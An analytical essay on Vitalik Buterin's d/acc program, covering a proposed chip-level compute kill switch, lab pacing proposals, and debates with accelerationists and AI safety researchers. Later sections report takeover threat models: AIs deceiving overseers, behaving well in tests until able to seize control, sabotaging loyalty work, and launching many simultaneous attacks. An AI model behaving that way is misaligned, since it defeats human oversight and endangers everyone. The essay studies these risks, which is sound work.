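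Liability deters even the richest companies only up to the amount they can pay. A company that would go bankrupt over $100 billion in damages has no further financial reason to prevent $10 trillion in damages, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Governments deal with a milder form of this problem by requiring drivers to buy insurance, but Buterin does not discuss this remedy. Liability can also do little about militaries.

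### A switch for the world's AI chips

If liability seemed insufficient, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) by 90 to 99% for one to two years. He calls this a soft pause, which people would use once, at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

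Registering AI hardware and verifying its location would be one way to prepare to slow AI development. In Vitalik Buterin's more ambitious version, manufacturers would put a trusted chip into every new industrial AI processor, but not into laptops or phones. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would publish digital signatures. The chip would let the processor run for another week only if all three signatures were valid, so any one of the bodies could stop the processors by refusing to sign.

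The same signatures would authorize every device, so a weapons laboratory's processors could run only if a university's could too, and nobody could quietly authorize one machine alone. The chip might also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would rule out secret ones. Buterin designed it this way because of militaries. Any agency or contractor can ask for an exemption from a shutdown ordered by law, but this system would have no way to grant one. A government with its own chip factory could still make processors without the lock, and Buterin relies on random inspections to guard against that.

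Because the signatures work for all the locked processors or for none, the bodies can't choose to leave 5% of them running. The 1 to 10% that survives is hardware outside the scheme, such as consumer machines and processors that small countries refuse to give up. Buterin accepts this gap to avoid putting spy chips in laptops. But the largest laboratories could lose nearly all their computing power while someone with a warehouse of unlocked processors kept running theirs. Medical researchers who use locked industrial hardware would also have to stop.

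Requiring all three signatures makes AI easy to stop and hard to restart. One captured institution can't keep the machines on by itself, but it could refuse to sign until it got something it wanted. Buterin still prefers this to the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin wants any restrictions to apply equally to everyone.

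### How much time the pause would buy

A cut in hardware matters less as researchers learn to train equally good models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests of AI on a single scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, researchers would make up for a tenfold cut in about 1.3 years (solving 6<sup>t</sup> = 10) and a hundredfold cut in about 2.6 years.

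The two ends of Buterin's range are very different policies. Two years of progress at this rate makes algorithms 36 times more efficient. After a two-year, 90% cut, laboratories could do the equivalent of 3.6 times as much training as just before the cut, and they would have passed the level that caused the alarm about eight months before the cut ended. If the cut were 99%, they could do only about a third as much as before it.

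Even the 90% cut would leave AI much less advanced than it would otherwise have been. But when the bodies resumed signing, laboratories' computing power would rise tenfold or a hundredfold within a week, and they would also have two years of better algorithms to use. The bodies could make the increase more gradual only by signing for some weeks and not others.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, gave reasons to worry about algorithms. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outside estimates of the number of operations had usually been too high.

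An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, performs around 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so about 8,000 of them could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. If algorithms became six times more efficient every year for five years, a single H100 could do the equivalent job in about a year. Buterin called his proposals "temporary stopgaps" because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. On these figures, his laptop prediction is slightly optimistic, but the hardware needed would still shrink enough to make the proposals temporary.

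Kaplan's disclosure alarmed some people who want international limits on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN pointed to Plan A, a proposed agreement under which developers would publish their algorithms while inspectors monitored every computing cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less computing than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough. Another user replied that a pause could not last as long, because secret projects would be easier. Vladimir Nesov was less worried. He pointed out that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones, and guessed that even with the latest improvements, a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

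These efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold like the one in SB 1047 more than they weaken Buterin's switch. Developers who need less compute can stay under a fixed threshold, which then no longer restrains them. The switch would still cut the world's available compute by 99%, however good the algorithms are by then. It would also reduce the number of AIs running at once, and Buterin thinks that number might decide a fight between humans and a runaway system.

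The calculations above also assume that algorithms keep improving at full speed during the pause, but this is unlikely because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With the same labor and a tenth of the compute, research would go at about 35% of its former speed, and better algorithms would take 3.6 years instead of 1.3 to make up for the cut. With a hundredth of the compute, research would go at about 13% of its former speed, and making up for the cut would take about 20 years.

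The formula may understate the slowdown because AI now does part of the labor, and it runs on the same processors that the pause would switch off. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half once one counts the extra computing that Anthropic would have bought for its faster researchers, and he concludes that this favors regulating research compute.

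Some improvements also work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Laboratories that had to return to smaller runs would lose some of the benefit of techniques they already knew.

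The 20-year figure is only a rough estimate, because the formula describes laboratories in ordinary times and no one has tested it on a cut of this size. During a pause, companies would probably turn away customers and give researchers whatever computing they had left, and the researchers would look for ideas they could test with little of it. Still, it is fairly clear that the figures of 1.3 and 2.6 years are closer to minimums than to best guesses, unless AI speeds up algorithmic progress well beyond sixfold a year before the pause begins. At tenfold a year, they would fall to one and two years.

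### The missing hardware

All this depends on a lock that was still under development in 2026. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology to make a slowdown possible. Buterin's version requires more than a device that reports where a processor is or what it is doing. The lock must hold even when the processor's owner, possibly a government, has physical access to it and a strong motive to break the lock.

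Processors already in data centers would not have the lock either. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year, no old processors were scrapped, and every new one had the lock, locked processors would supply 90% of the total after about two years and 99% after a little over four. If superintelligence could be five years away, as in the case Buterin considers, manufacturers would have to start adding the lock almost at once. He says that just having the switch would do developers little harm, so there is a good case for building it early. But that means asking governments to agree on it before there is an emergency.

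### Buterin's support for a slowdown

At first Buterin wanted a switch for cutting computing power instead of a general slowdown. In December 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centers. Buterin disagreed in a post on X the same week. He preferred being able to cut computing power by 90 to 99%, and he worried about the effect of limits on smaller, decentralized data centers (Basu, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, Asianet Newsable, 2025).

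In February 2026, Buterin argued that treating AI as a sprint toward artificial general intelligence encourages reckless speed, Unchained reported. By November 9 he supported slowing the race to build data centers, according to Francis (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*. This goes further than his January 2025 proposal, which would have let companies build as much as they liked until a crisis came, but it does not commit him to Sanders's complete halt and is compatible with also wanting an emergency switch. Within a month he was arguing for international oversight and against letting one supposedly safe company gain a decisive lead, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, so he had not decided to trust the leading laboratories to manage the slowdown.

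### Limits from the laboratories

By then the laboratories had proposals of their own. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI, so that work on its risks could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He would also keep American export controls on chips. Buterin had described such controls as resting on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side".

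Amodei's November essay outlined a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to research more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Anthropic also postponed its next major training run until January 2027.

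Two weeks is a very short wait. At sixfold a year, algorithms improve by about 7% in that time, and Anthropic's researchers can keep using their older models in the meantime. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow down to about 85, when the driver needed to stop. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach the dangerous level, as he supposed they might be, the two-week waits would add up to 12 weeks.

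On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting capability itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if the safeguards are demanding and someone can refuse permission, but the two principles alone do not establish either condition.

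The yardstick they had in mind, perplexity, comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a floor that developers agreed not to go below until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

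This limit has an advantage over a limit on compute because it also accounts for better pretraining algorithms, which lower the loss even if the developer uses no extra hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it a good candidate for one measure among several and quoted a commenter, Tenobrus, who thought it much better than compute alone for this reason.

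Kaplan replied that it misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also alter their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. They would probably shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended.

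Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would fail to prevent. It found that open-weight reasoning models with similar perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. If the same is true of closed models, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, especially if a limit left developers with no other way to improve. Buterin's switch does not have this gap, because reinforcement learning needs processors too.

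Besides the loss, Kaplan would track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also recommended that legal rules for large developers apply from 10<sup>25</sup> operations of compute instead of 10<sup>26</sup>, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported, although Anthropic expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Algorithmic improvement of sixfold a year would cancel out this tenfold reduction in about 1.3 years.

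Unlike Buterin's switch, the 14-day wait needs no new hardware, and Anthropic could adopt or drop it immediately. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked why anyone should let the industry police itself. Amodei proposes legislation, which would at least bind his competitors. Buterin would give the decision to three international bodies, which do not yet have the power to make it.

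## What accelerationists accept and reject

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, would not want any international body to have that power. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he said that concentrated power becomes "a magnet for power-seeking parasites". Verdon runs Extropic, a company designing energy-efficient AI chips, so he has a commercial interest in AI going ahead. His views are milder than his posts. He told the interviewers that he created Jezos as a character who would take the extreme opposite of the prevailing opinion, because social media rewards extremes. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a commentary on his debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, gives the more careful Verdon a separate name, "Actually Based Beff Jezos".

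### Accelerate or die

Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die". Genes, ideas, companies and countries compete to persist in a changing world, and he thinks whatever doesn't change will die out. Some historical evidence supports this view. Qing China lost the First Opium War to Britain, which had far fewer people, partly because the British had steamships and better guns.

China's problem, though, was being behind Britain. If every country developed AI at half the speed, none would fall behind the others, so the example is a good argument only against one country slowing down alone.

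Verdon also has an argument that doesn't depend on rivals. He imagines one Earth that accelerates and another that a world government holds back. When an asteroid comes, only the first can protect itself. This is a reason to want advanced technology eventually, but an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives perhaps once in 100 million years, so a ten-year delay adds a risk of about one in ten million. If the delay reduced the chance of extinction from AI by a thousandth of a percentage point, that reduction would be a hundred times as large as the added asteroid risk.

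Ordinary deaths are a much better reason to hurry. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Anyone who also counts people not yet born would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Whether the delay is justified therefore depends on the empirical question of how much it would reduce the risk and the moral question of how much future people count. Andreessen assumes that a year's delay would add almost no safety when he calls slowing AI a form of murder.

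### Can people cut only the bad risks?

Verdon accuses people who fear AI of trying to "kill variance". In a market, many people try different things, and a few find something no planner would have thought of. He cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher, whose theorem links how fast natural selection improves a population to how much its members vary in fitness. Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, suggested that worried people would accept plenty of variance if they could keep the risk of disaster low. Verdon replied that this trade is impossible because the great discoveries are also rare, extreme events.

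But selection improves a population only because some members survive when others fail, as happens when startups fail but not when humanity goes extinct. Verdon compares cautious people to savers who stay out of the stock market and never grow rich, but even bold investors avoid bets that could cost them everything. A hypothetical civilization might gamble once a decade, with a 90% chance of becoming ten times richer and a 10% chance of extinction. Each gamble would multiply its expected wealth by nine, but it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

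People also often reduce the risk of harm without giving up the chance of benefit. Researchers who handle dangerous germs behind sealed doors and air filters can still discover a vaccine. Buterin's program depends on there being many more cases like that.

Verdon also thinks that dwelling on a disaster makes it more likely, an effect he calls hyperstition. For example, scientists who fear terrible viruses might start studying them, and one might then leak from a laboratory. This worry is reasonable for research that creates a danger in order to study it, but it hardly applies to masks or cleaner air, which don't require anyone to make a virus.

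### From physics to values

Verdon wants to base morality on thermodynamics. A living thing has to keep taking in free energy, which is energy that can do useful work, to stay organized. Verdon adds that a system has to predict its surroundings to keep finding energy, so the systems that last tend to become more intelligent. He concludes that capturing more free energy and becoming more intelligent are good.

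Verdon measures civilizations on the Kardashev scale, which ranks them by the energy they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a civilization that uses P watts scores (log<sub>10</sub> P − 6) / 10. Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts and scores 0.73. Doubling its energy use would add 0.03, whether the extra power ran hospitals or casinos. Verdon counts only energy that goes toward sustaining and growing civilization, but someone has to decide which uses qualify, because the scale doesn't distinguish between them.

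The claim that living things need free energy is ordinary physics. The claim about intelligence describes a tendency at most, since bacteria have lasted more than three billion years without brains. The conclusion about what is good doesn't follow from either claim. As the philosopher David Hume pointed out, you can't infer what ought to happen from facts about what happens without a premise about what matters. Verdon adds the premise that persistence and growth matter most, which people may accept but can't derive from the laws of physics.

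Verdon replies that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, so it is better to measure survival directly. He thinks maximizing pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs, and he likens complaints that e/acc doesn't center on humans to complaints that Galileo moved the Earth from the center of the universe. He may be right about why pain evolved, but someone with a harmless, incurable pain still has a good reason to want it gone.

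Verdon doesn't seem to rely on his yardstick either. When asked for a nightmare scenario, he described a world government whose single AI can persuade the public of anything, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". Such a government might last for centuries and use a lot of energy. He predicts it would stagnate, but few people would choose death over slow growth. He evidently values freedom for its own sake, as Buterin does. That is a more persuasive reason to fear a world government than anything in thermodynamics.

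Verdon and Buterin differ more over the place of humans. Both are interested in merging with machines and uploading minds. Buterin wants the merger so that humans keep control of their future. Verdon hopes that humans and machines will live in symbiosis, but he wants a morality that doesn't favor brains over chips. He says he is at peace with every path, including one where the machines have nothing to do with people.

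### Power for whoever steers

Verdon and Hsu argue that a real halt to AI would need a world government, because any country left out would win the race. That government would have to watch, in Verdon's words, "every person in a basement". People who want power would try to take it over, and whoever succeeded would control everyone. Good intentions wouldn't prevent this. Verdon considers Anthropic's Dario Amodei a good person but thinks someone less honest could take over the company. By Verdon's account, Anthropic had already lost control of how the US government used its model.

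This is mainly an empirical argument about institutions, and people have often abused emergency powers. Its weak point is the claim about basements, because inspectors can watch chip factories and data centers instead as long as advanced AI needs thousands of specialized processors. Better algorithms will reduce that number, which will gradually strengthen Verdon's point.

The argument also applies only to restraint. Balvi needed no power over anyone to fund research on air-quality testers. Accelerationists also have broader objections, including that planners can't tell good technologies from bad ones and that one regulation leads to others.

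Verdon accepts that private power can be dangerous too, and he calls a huge gap in AI capabilities the greatest danger. He relies on competition and open-source models to keep that gap small. He also wants people to own personal AIs and to have a right to AI compute equivalent to the US Second Amendment's right to bear arms.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours why competition might fail. Suppose one AI starts with an ability of 1.1 and another with 1.0. If both double every year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But suppose each AI's growth rate is proportional to its own ability, because smarter AIs are better at improving themselves. In the simplest equation of this kind, dx/dt = x<sup>2</sup>, the leader reaches 110 after 0.9 years while its rival reaches 10. The leader's ability would become infinite a few days later, so real growth can't follow this equation for long. Rivals can also copy the leader,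 especially if its models are open. Still, a small lead could become decisive before they catch up, and Verdon has no remedy for that case without some central authority.

Verdon is also inconsistent about whether people can steer technology. He told Manifold that nobody has the power to stop progress, but later in the interview said that "the world is way more steerable than you think". The two statements are compatible if people can't stop technology but can change which parts of it come first. Verdon left quantum computing to work on efficient AI chips for roughly that reason, and he says he wants to steer the "tech tree". He is practicing a kind of differential technology development, with a different aim from Buterin's.

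### Rivals who won't wait

An interviewer asked Verdon whether he would want China to pause if the United States did. He said that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because AI offers too much. He dislikes comparisons with nuclear weapons, which he considers purely destructive. He has a point, since governments find it harder to give up a technology that also cures diseases and makes them rich.

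Whether governments would cheat depends on what they expect to gain and how likely they are to get caught. If a government gains 100 from successful cheating and loses 300 if caught, it benefits on average only when the chance of detection is below 25%. Verdon's prediction therefore depends on poor inspection and on leaders believing they could control what they built. A government that expected a superintelligence to kill its own citizens would have little reason to build one secretly.

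If Verdon is right about cheating, Buterin's pause could be dangerous for the countries that honor it. But people would then need vaccines and secure software even more, because someone would be building dangerous AI despite the treaty.

### The debate of March 2026

Buterin and Verdon debated on March 25, 2026, on a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). According to the program notes for *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the central question was "Can acceleration be steered, or is that beyond our control?" The hosts were Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, and Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer. Lazzarin was not neutral, since a16z's rebroadcast page, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), also lists an episode of his called *The Case Against an AI Pause*.

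The discussion lasted 98 minutes and began with thermodynamics. About 18 minutes went to open source, open hardware and AI that people run on their own machines, and about eight went to whether AI development should slow down.

The two men agree most about open source. Both fear that a single laboratory will get too far ahead. Verdon says that Anthropic is obsessed with building a "singleton", one AI that dominates all others. In December 2026, Buterin argued against "Plan C", a proposal for safety-minded laboratories to use their lead to push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he feared the plan would make even those laboratories distrust one another, and that he wanted more defensive capacity and wider access to open-weight models instead.

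Buterin and Verdon disagree much more about what a delay would accomplish. Buterin would use the time to prepare defenses, while Verdon expects the people who enforce the delay to use it to entrench themselves.

Verdon has nevertheless moved a little toward regulation. In the debate with Leahy, he eventually agreed that some technologies might rightly be banned, according to a viewer's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. He told Manifold that he used to favor pure decentralization but now thinks some balance matters. Because so little information reaches the people at the top, he wants them to make only a few simple decisions, as the US Federal Reserve does when it sets an interest rate. Buterin's emergency switch fits this description well, since the bodies that control it can only turn all the locked processors on or off. Verdon would object mainly to who those bodies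 are.

Verdon opposes regulating AI until people understand how it works. This reverses the precautionary principle by putting the burden of proof on the regulator. Both approaches have the same problem, because people may have to decide before they have the evidence.

In his 2023 essay, Buterin wrote that he sympathized with e/acc in many contexts, and he criticized the US Food and Drug Administration for being far too willing to delay new drugs. Verdon would like nearly everything, not only medicine, to move faster than regulators now allow.

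### Steering without a center

Eli Dourado and Robin Hanson, the economists on Devcon's d/acc panel, also gave their own talks there, suggesting ways to steer technology without giving anyone much power.

Dourado, chief economist at the Abundance Institute, commented on a draft of Buterin's 2023 essay. In *The political economy of d/acc*, Dourado (2024) argued that economic history is full of privately provided public goods, and that the same methods might reduce the risks of AI without central control. The best-known example in economics is the English lighthouse. Ronald Coase showed in 1974 that private owners had built and run many lighthouses, though economists had long assumed that only governments would. But those owners could charge shipowners only because the Crown had given them the right to collect fees in port. There is no equally obvious place to collect a fee for preventing a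 pandemic.

Hanson, who has promoted betting markets for 35 years, described in *Public epistemics and futarchy* (2024) how they could give neutral estimates on disputed questions and help groups make decisions. In a decision market, people might bet on whether the world will avoid a major pandemic before 2040, with one set of bets that counts only if governments pay for better ventilation and another that counts only if they don't. If the prices imply a 92% chance with better ventilation and 88% without it, traders expect the ventilation to help.

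This partly answers Verdon's complaint that a central planner knows too little, because anyone with relevant knowledge can profit by trading on it. But somebody still has to choose what the market measures. The method also works worst for human extinction, the danger that worries Buterin most. Nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen, so traders have no financial reason to estimate its probability correctly.

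### Dropping the defense from d/acc

The day after Buterin published his idea, the Taiwanese news site BlockTempo explained d/acc as "decentralized accelerationism" and left out defense. Clifford's def/acc later left out decentralization instead.

Buterin wrote in *d/acc* that some people who use his label want decentralized technology as fast as possible, and some of them describe their focus as "offense". Others are more moderate enthusiasts for decentralized AI who, in his view, pay too little attention to defense. He warned in reply that a decentralized e/acc might stop the group they fear from taking over, but the constant danger of catastrophe would remain.

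A simple calculation supports him. If a million people each have a tool that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it that way in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. A balance of power can discourage people who want to rule, since others can resist them, but it does much less to discourage someone who only wants to destroy.

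Verdon replies that better AI will also strengthen computer systems and human biology against attack. He and Buterin want many of the same protections, but Verdon expects them to arrive without anyone prioritizing them. He may be right in fields where defenders have more money and better AI than attackers. But he gives no general reason to expect the protections to arrive before new means of attack, and until they arrive, wide access to AI helps attackers too.

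### Weapons and the right side

Some accelerationists are enthusiastic about military technology. Andreessen's manifesto called a technologically strong America "a force for good in a dangerous world". The war in Ukraine makes that easy to believe, but Buterin argued in 2023 that enthusiasm for military technology in general requires believing that the leading technological power will be in the right in most conflicts, now and in the future. He asked whether supporters of e/acc had to be "America maximalists", betting everything on one country's morals and its continued success.

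Weapons can outlast the politics that made them seem safe. In the 1970s, the United States sold dozens of F-14 fighters to Iran, then an ally under the shah. After the 1979 revolution, the Islamic Republic kept flying them.

Accelerationists can reply that hostile countries will develop weapons anyway, and that a democracy without good ones may lose. That reply is strong in Ukraine's case. But it only justifies keeping up with a particular enemy, whereas Buterin objects to treating military technology as good in itself. Verdon has a further reason to share that objection, since governments are the main buyers of weapons and he calls them "the last people I want in charge of AI".

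## What AI safety advocates accept and reject

AI safety advocates tend to accept the restraint in Buterin's program, which is what accelerationists mostly object to, but they doubt that its defenses would be enough. They still liked his first essay. Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded much of the research on AI risk, read it in draft. On November 28, 2023, the day after it came out, Oliver Habryka posted it on LessWrong, the forum he runs, where many people who fear AI discuss the technology. Habryka agreed with a lot of it but had "conflicting feelings" about trying to create movements and ideologies. Rob Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that it was an essay he "particularly liked". One LessWrong reader pointed out that the essay couldn't unite everybody, because some people think the world must also slow or pause certain technologies.

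In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) liked that Buterin's essay "manages tensions" instead of offering a total vision of society. He counts both Marxism-Leninism and e/acc as total visions, and he thinks such visions work horribly in practice.

Nielsen's main practical question was how the market would have to change to make safety profitable. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. He also doubted that open-source software gives ordinary people much control. He can rewrite his web browser in principle, but in practice he takes what its makers give him.

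### Too little time

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI by 2027. In one of its two endings, the AIs deceive everyone and kill humanity by 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) granted most of the story for the sake of argument but disputed that ending. He thought a world with such advanced technology would also have excellent defenses. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then.

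Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could install such defenses fast enough, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. The leading company might have bought or crushed its competitors, and he guessed that even a six-month lead would be too large to overcome. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of each other, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a careful company back by more than three months.

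The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months hardly matters if an attacker needs years to build the physical equipment for a takeover. Who is right depends on what the attack requires. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, which would give it at least 5,000 years of thought in six months. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would slow it down. They would matter much less if the attack only required breaking into computers or persuading officials.

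Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doubted that people build defenses early even when they can. In the same discussion, he asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. Programmers did fix most of the Year 2000 bug before it could do much damage, but they knew the exact date it would take effect.

Buterin admits that his case gets stronger the later superintelligence arrives, and he expects it later than 2027. Kokotajlo agrees that more time would leave more room for defenses, and says he and his co-authors never expected events to move quite as fast as the title "AI 2027" suggests. His group's next scenario, from July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if nobody slows it down. Four years is enough time to put air filters in many schools and hospitals, but very little time to secure most of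 the world's software. Buterin added the soft pause to his program for cases like this.

### Only one attempt

In Buterin's environmental examples, people lived with the damage for years while they worked on a remedy. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, four years after London's Great Smog killed thousands. Nobody could respond that way to a failure that killed everyone.

MIRI thinks superintelligence would be such a case. It expects AI to pass human ability soon after reaching it. An AI has to keep pursuing a goal around obstacles to finish long, difficult projects, as the chess program Stockfish keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. Developers train AIs by rewarding behavior and have no reliable way to choose or check the goals that result. A weak AI with the wrong goal would do best to behave well until it could take over, so good behavior in tests is poor evidence of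 what it will do once it has a real chance. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one defender of MIRI's argument questioned whether gradual progress would help, comparing AI developers to a city raising a dragon. The keepers can learn a great deal from a baby dragon, but it will one day be able to burn the city, and what they have learned must then work the first time on an animal they have never handled. If 24 things change as the dragon matures, and the keepers saw early signs of 12 and imagined six more in advance, the remaining six will still surprise them.

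A critic replied that conditions always change somewhat, so MIRI has to show why this particular change would ruin the methods that worked before. The critic's example was that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The critic also thought that a few years with AIs of roughly human ability, before vastly superhuman ones, would make a takeover about a third as likely, because people could put those AIs to work on safety.

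Neither commenter discussed how Buterin's defenses affect this dispute. Secure computers and cleaner air raise the level of ability an AI would need for its first serious attack to be fatal. People would survive more of the early failures and could learn from them. But the defenses would only postpone the single attempt, which developers would still face at some level of AI ability.

How reassuring defenses are depends on how likely one thought disaster was without them. If defenses prevented a third of AI catastrophes, Buterin's 10% estimate would fall to about 7%, and a 90% estimate would fall to 60%. Hardly anyone who believed the risk was 60% would agree to go ahead with AI development.

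### Whether AI suits attackers and large organizations

Another comment on LessWrong raised the possibility that AI itself works against defense, decentralization and democracy. It drew on two older posts by the computer scientist Wei Dai.

Dai argues that it is easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. Success at manipulation is easy to measure by counting how many people buy the product or change their vote. A protective AI has to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, and nobody has a good definition of the difference. It could perhaps learn from what people thought of their decisions a month later, but that signal is slow, and a skilled manipulator would influence it too.

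On decentralization, he argued that companies stop growing partly because employees have their own aims and managers have to coordinate and supervise them. Copies of a single AI could share the same aims, so a company staffed by them could profitably take over a much larger part of the economy. He added that AI may speed up science more than moral and political wisdom, since developers can check an answer in mathematics much more easily than one in philosophy.

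To counter manipulation by AI, Buterin wants everyone to have a loyal AI that runs on their own device, so that anyone facing a superhuman persuader would have a capable adviser. Kokotajlo objects that nobody may be able to build a trustworthy adviser in time. In the ending where humanity dies, OpenBrain wrongly believes it has made its AIs loyal. If a smaller group later worked out how to make AIs loyal, OpenBrain and its AIs might sabotage the effort.

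Buterin has less to offer on how to keep a few AIs from dominating. He wrote in 2023 that a balance of power among many AIs looked unstable to him, and Nielsen agreed, since markets for information often end up with one or two winners. If they are right, competition alone would undo decentralization, so it would need continual support from laws, funding or public pressure.

### A superintelligence that can choose its method

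In January 2025, Buterin listed three ways AI might take over: hacking into computers, making a "super-plague", or turning people against one another. Bitcoinist, which quoted him, noted that he had a defense in mind for each. MIRI replies, in effect, that the list is too short, because a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once, including some that no human has thought of, and would need only one to work.

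If the attacks are independent, defenders who stop each one with 95% probability have an 86% chance of stopping all three on Buterin's list, but only a 0.6% chance of stopping 100 different attacks. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, they would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.9%. Real attacks would not be independent, because an AI caught hacking a power company might lose its computers before it could try anything else.

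Kokotajlo therefore disagrees with Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") over pursuing attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"). Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't practical. For superintelligence, he thinks the best protection is making sure the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy.

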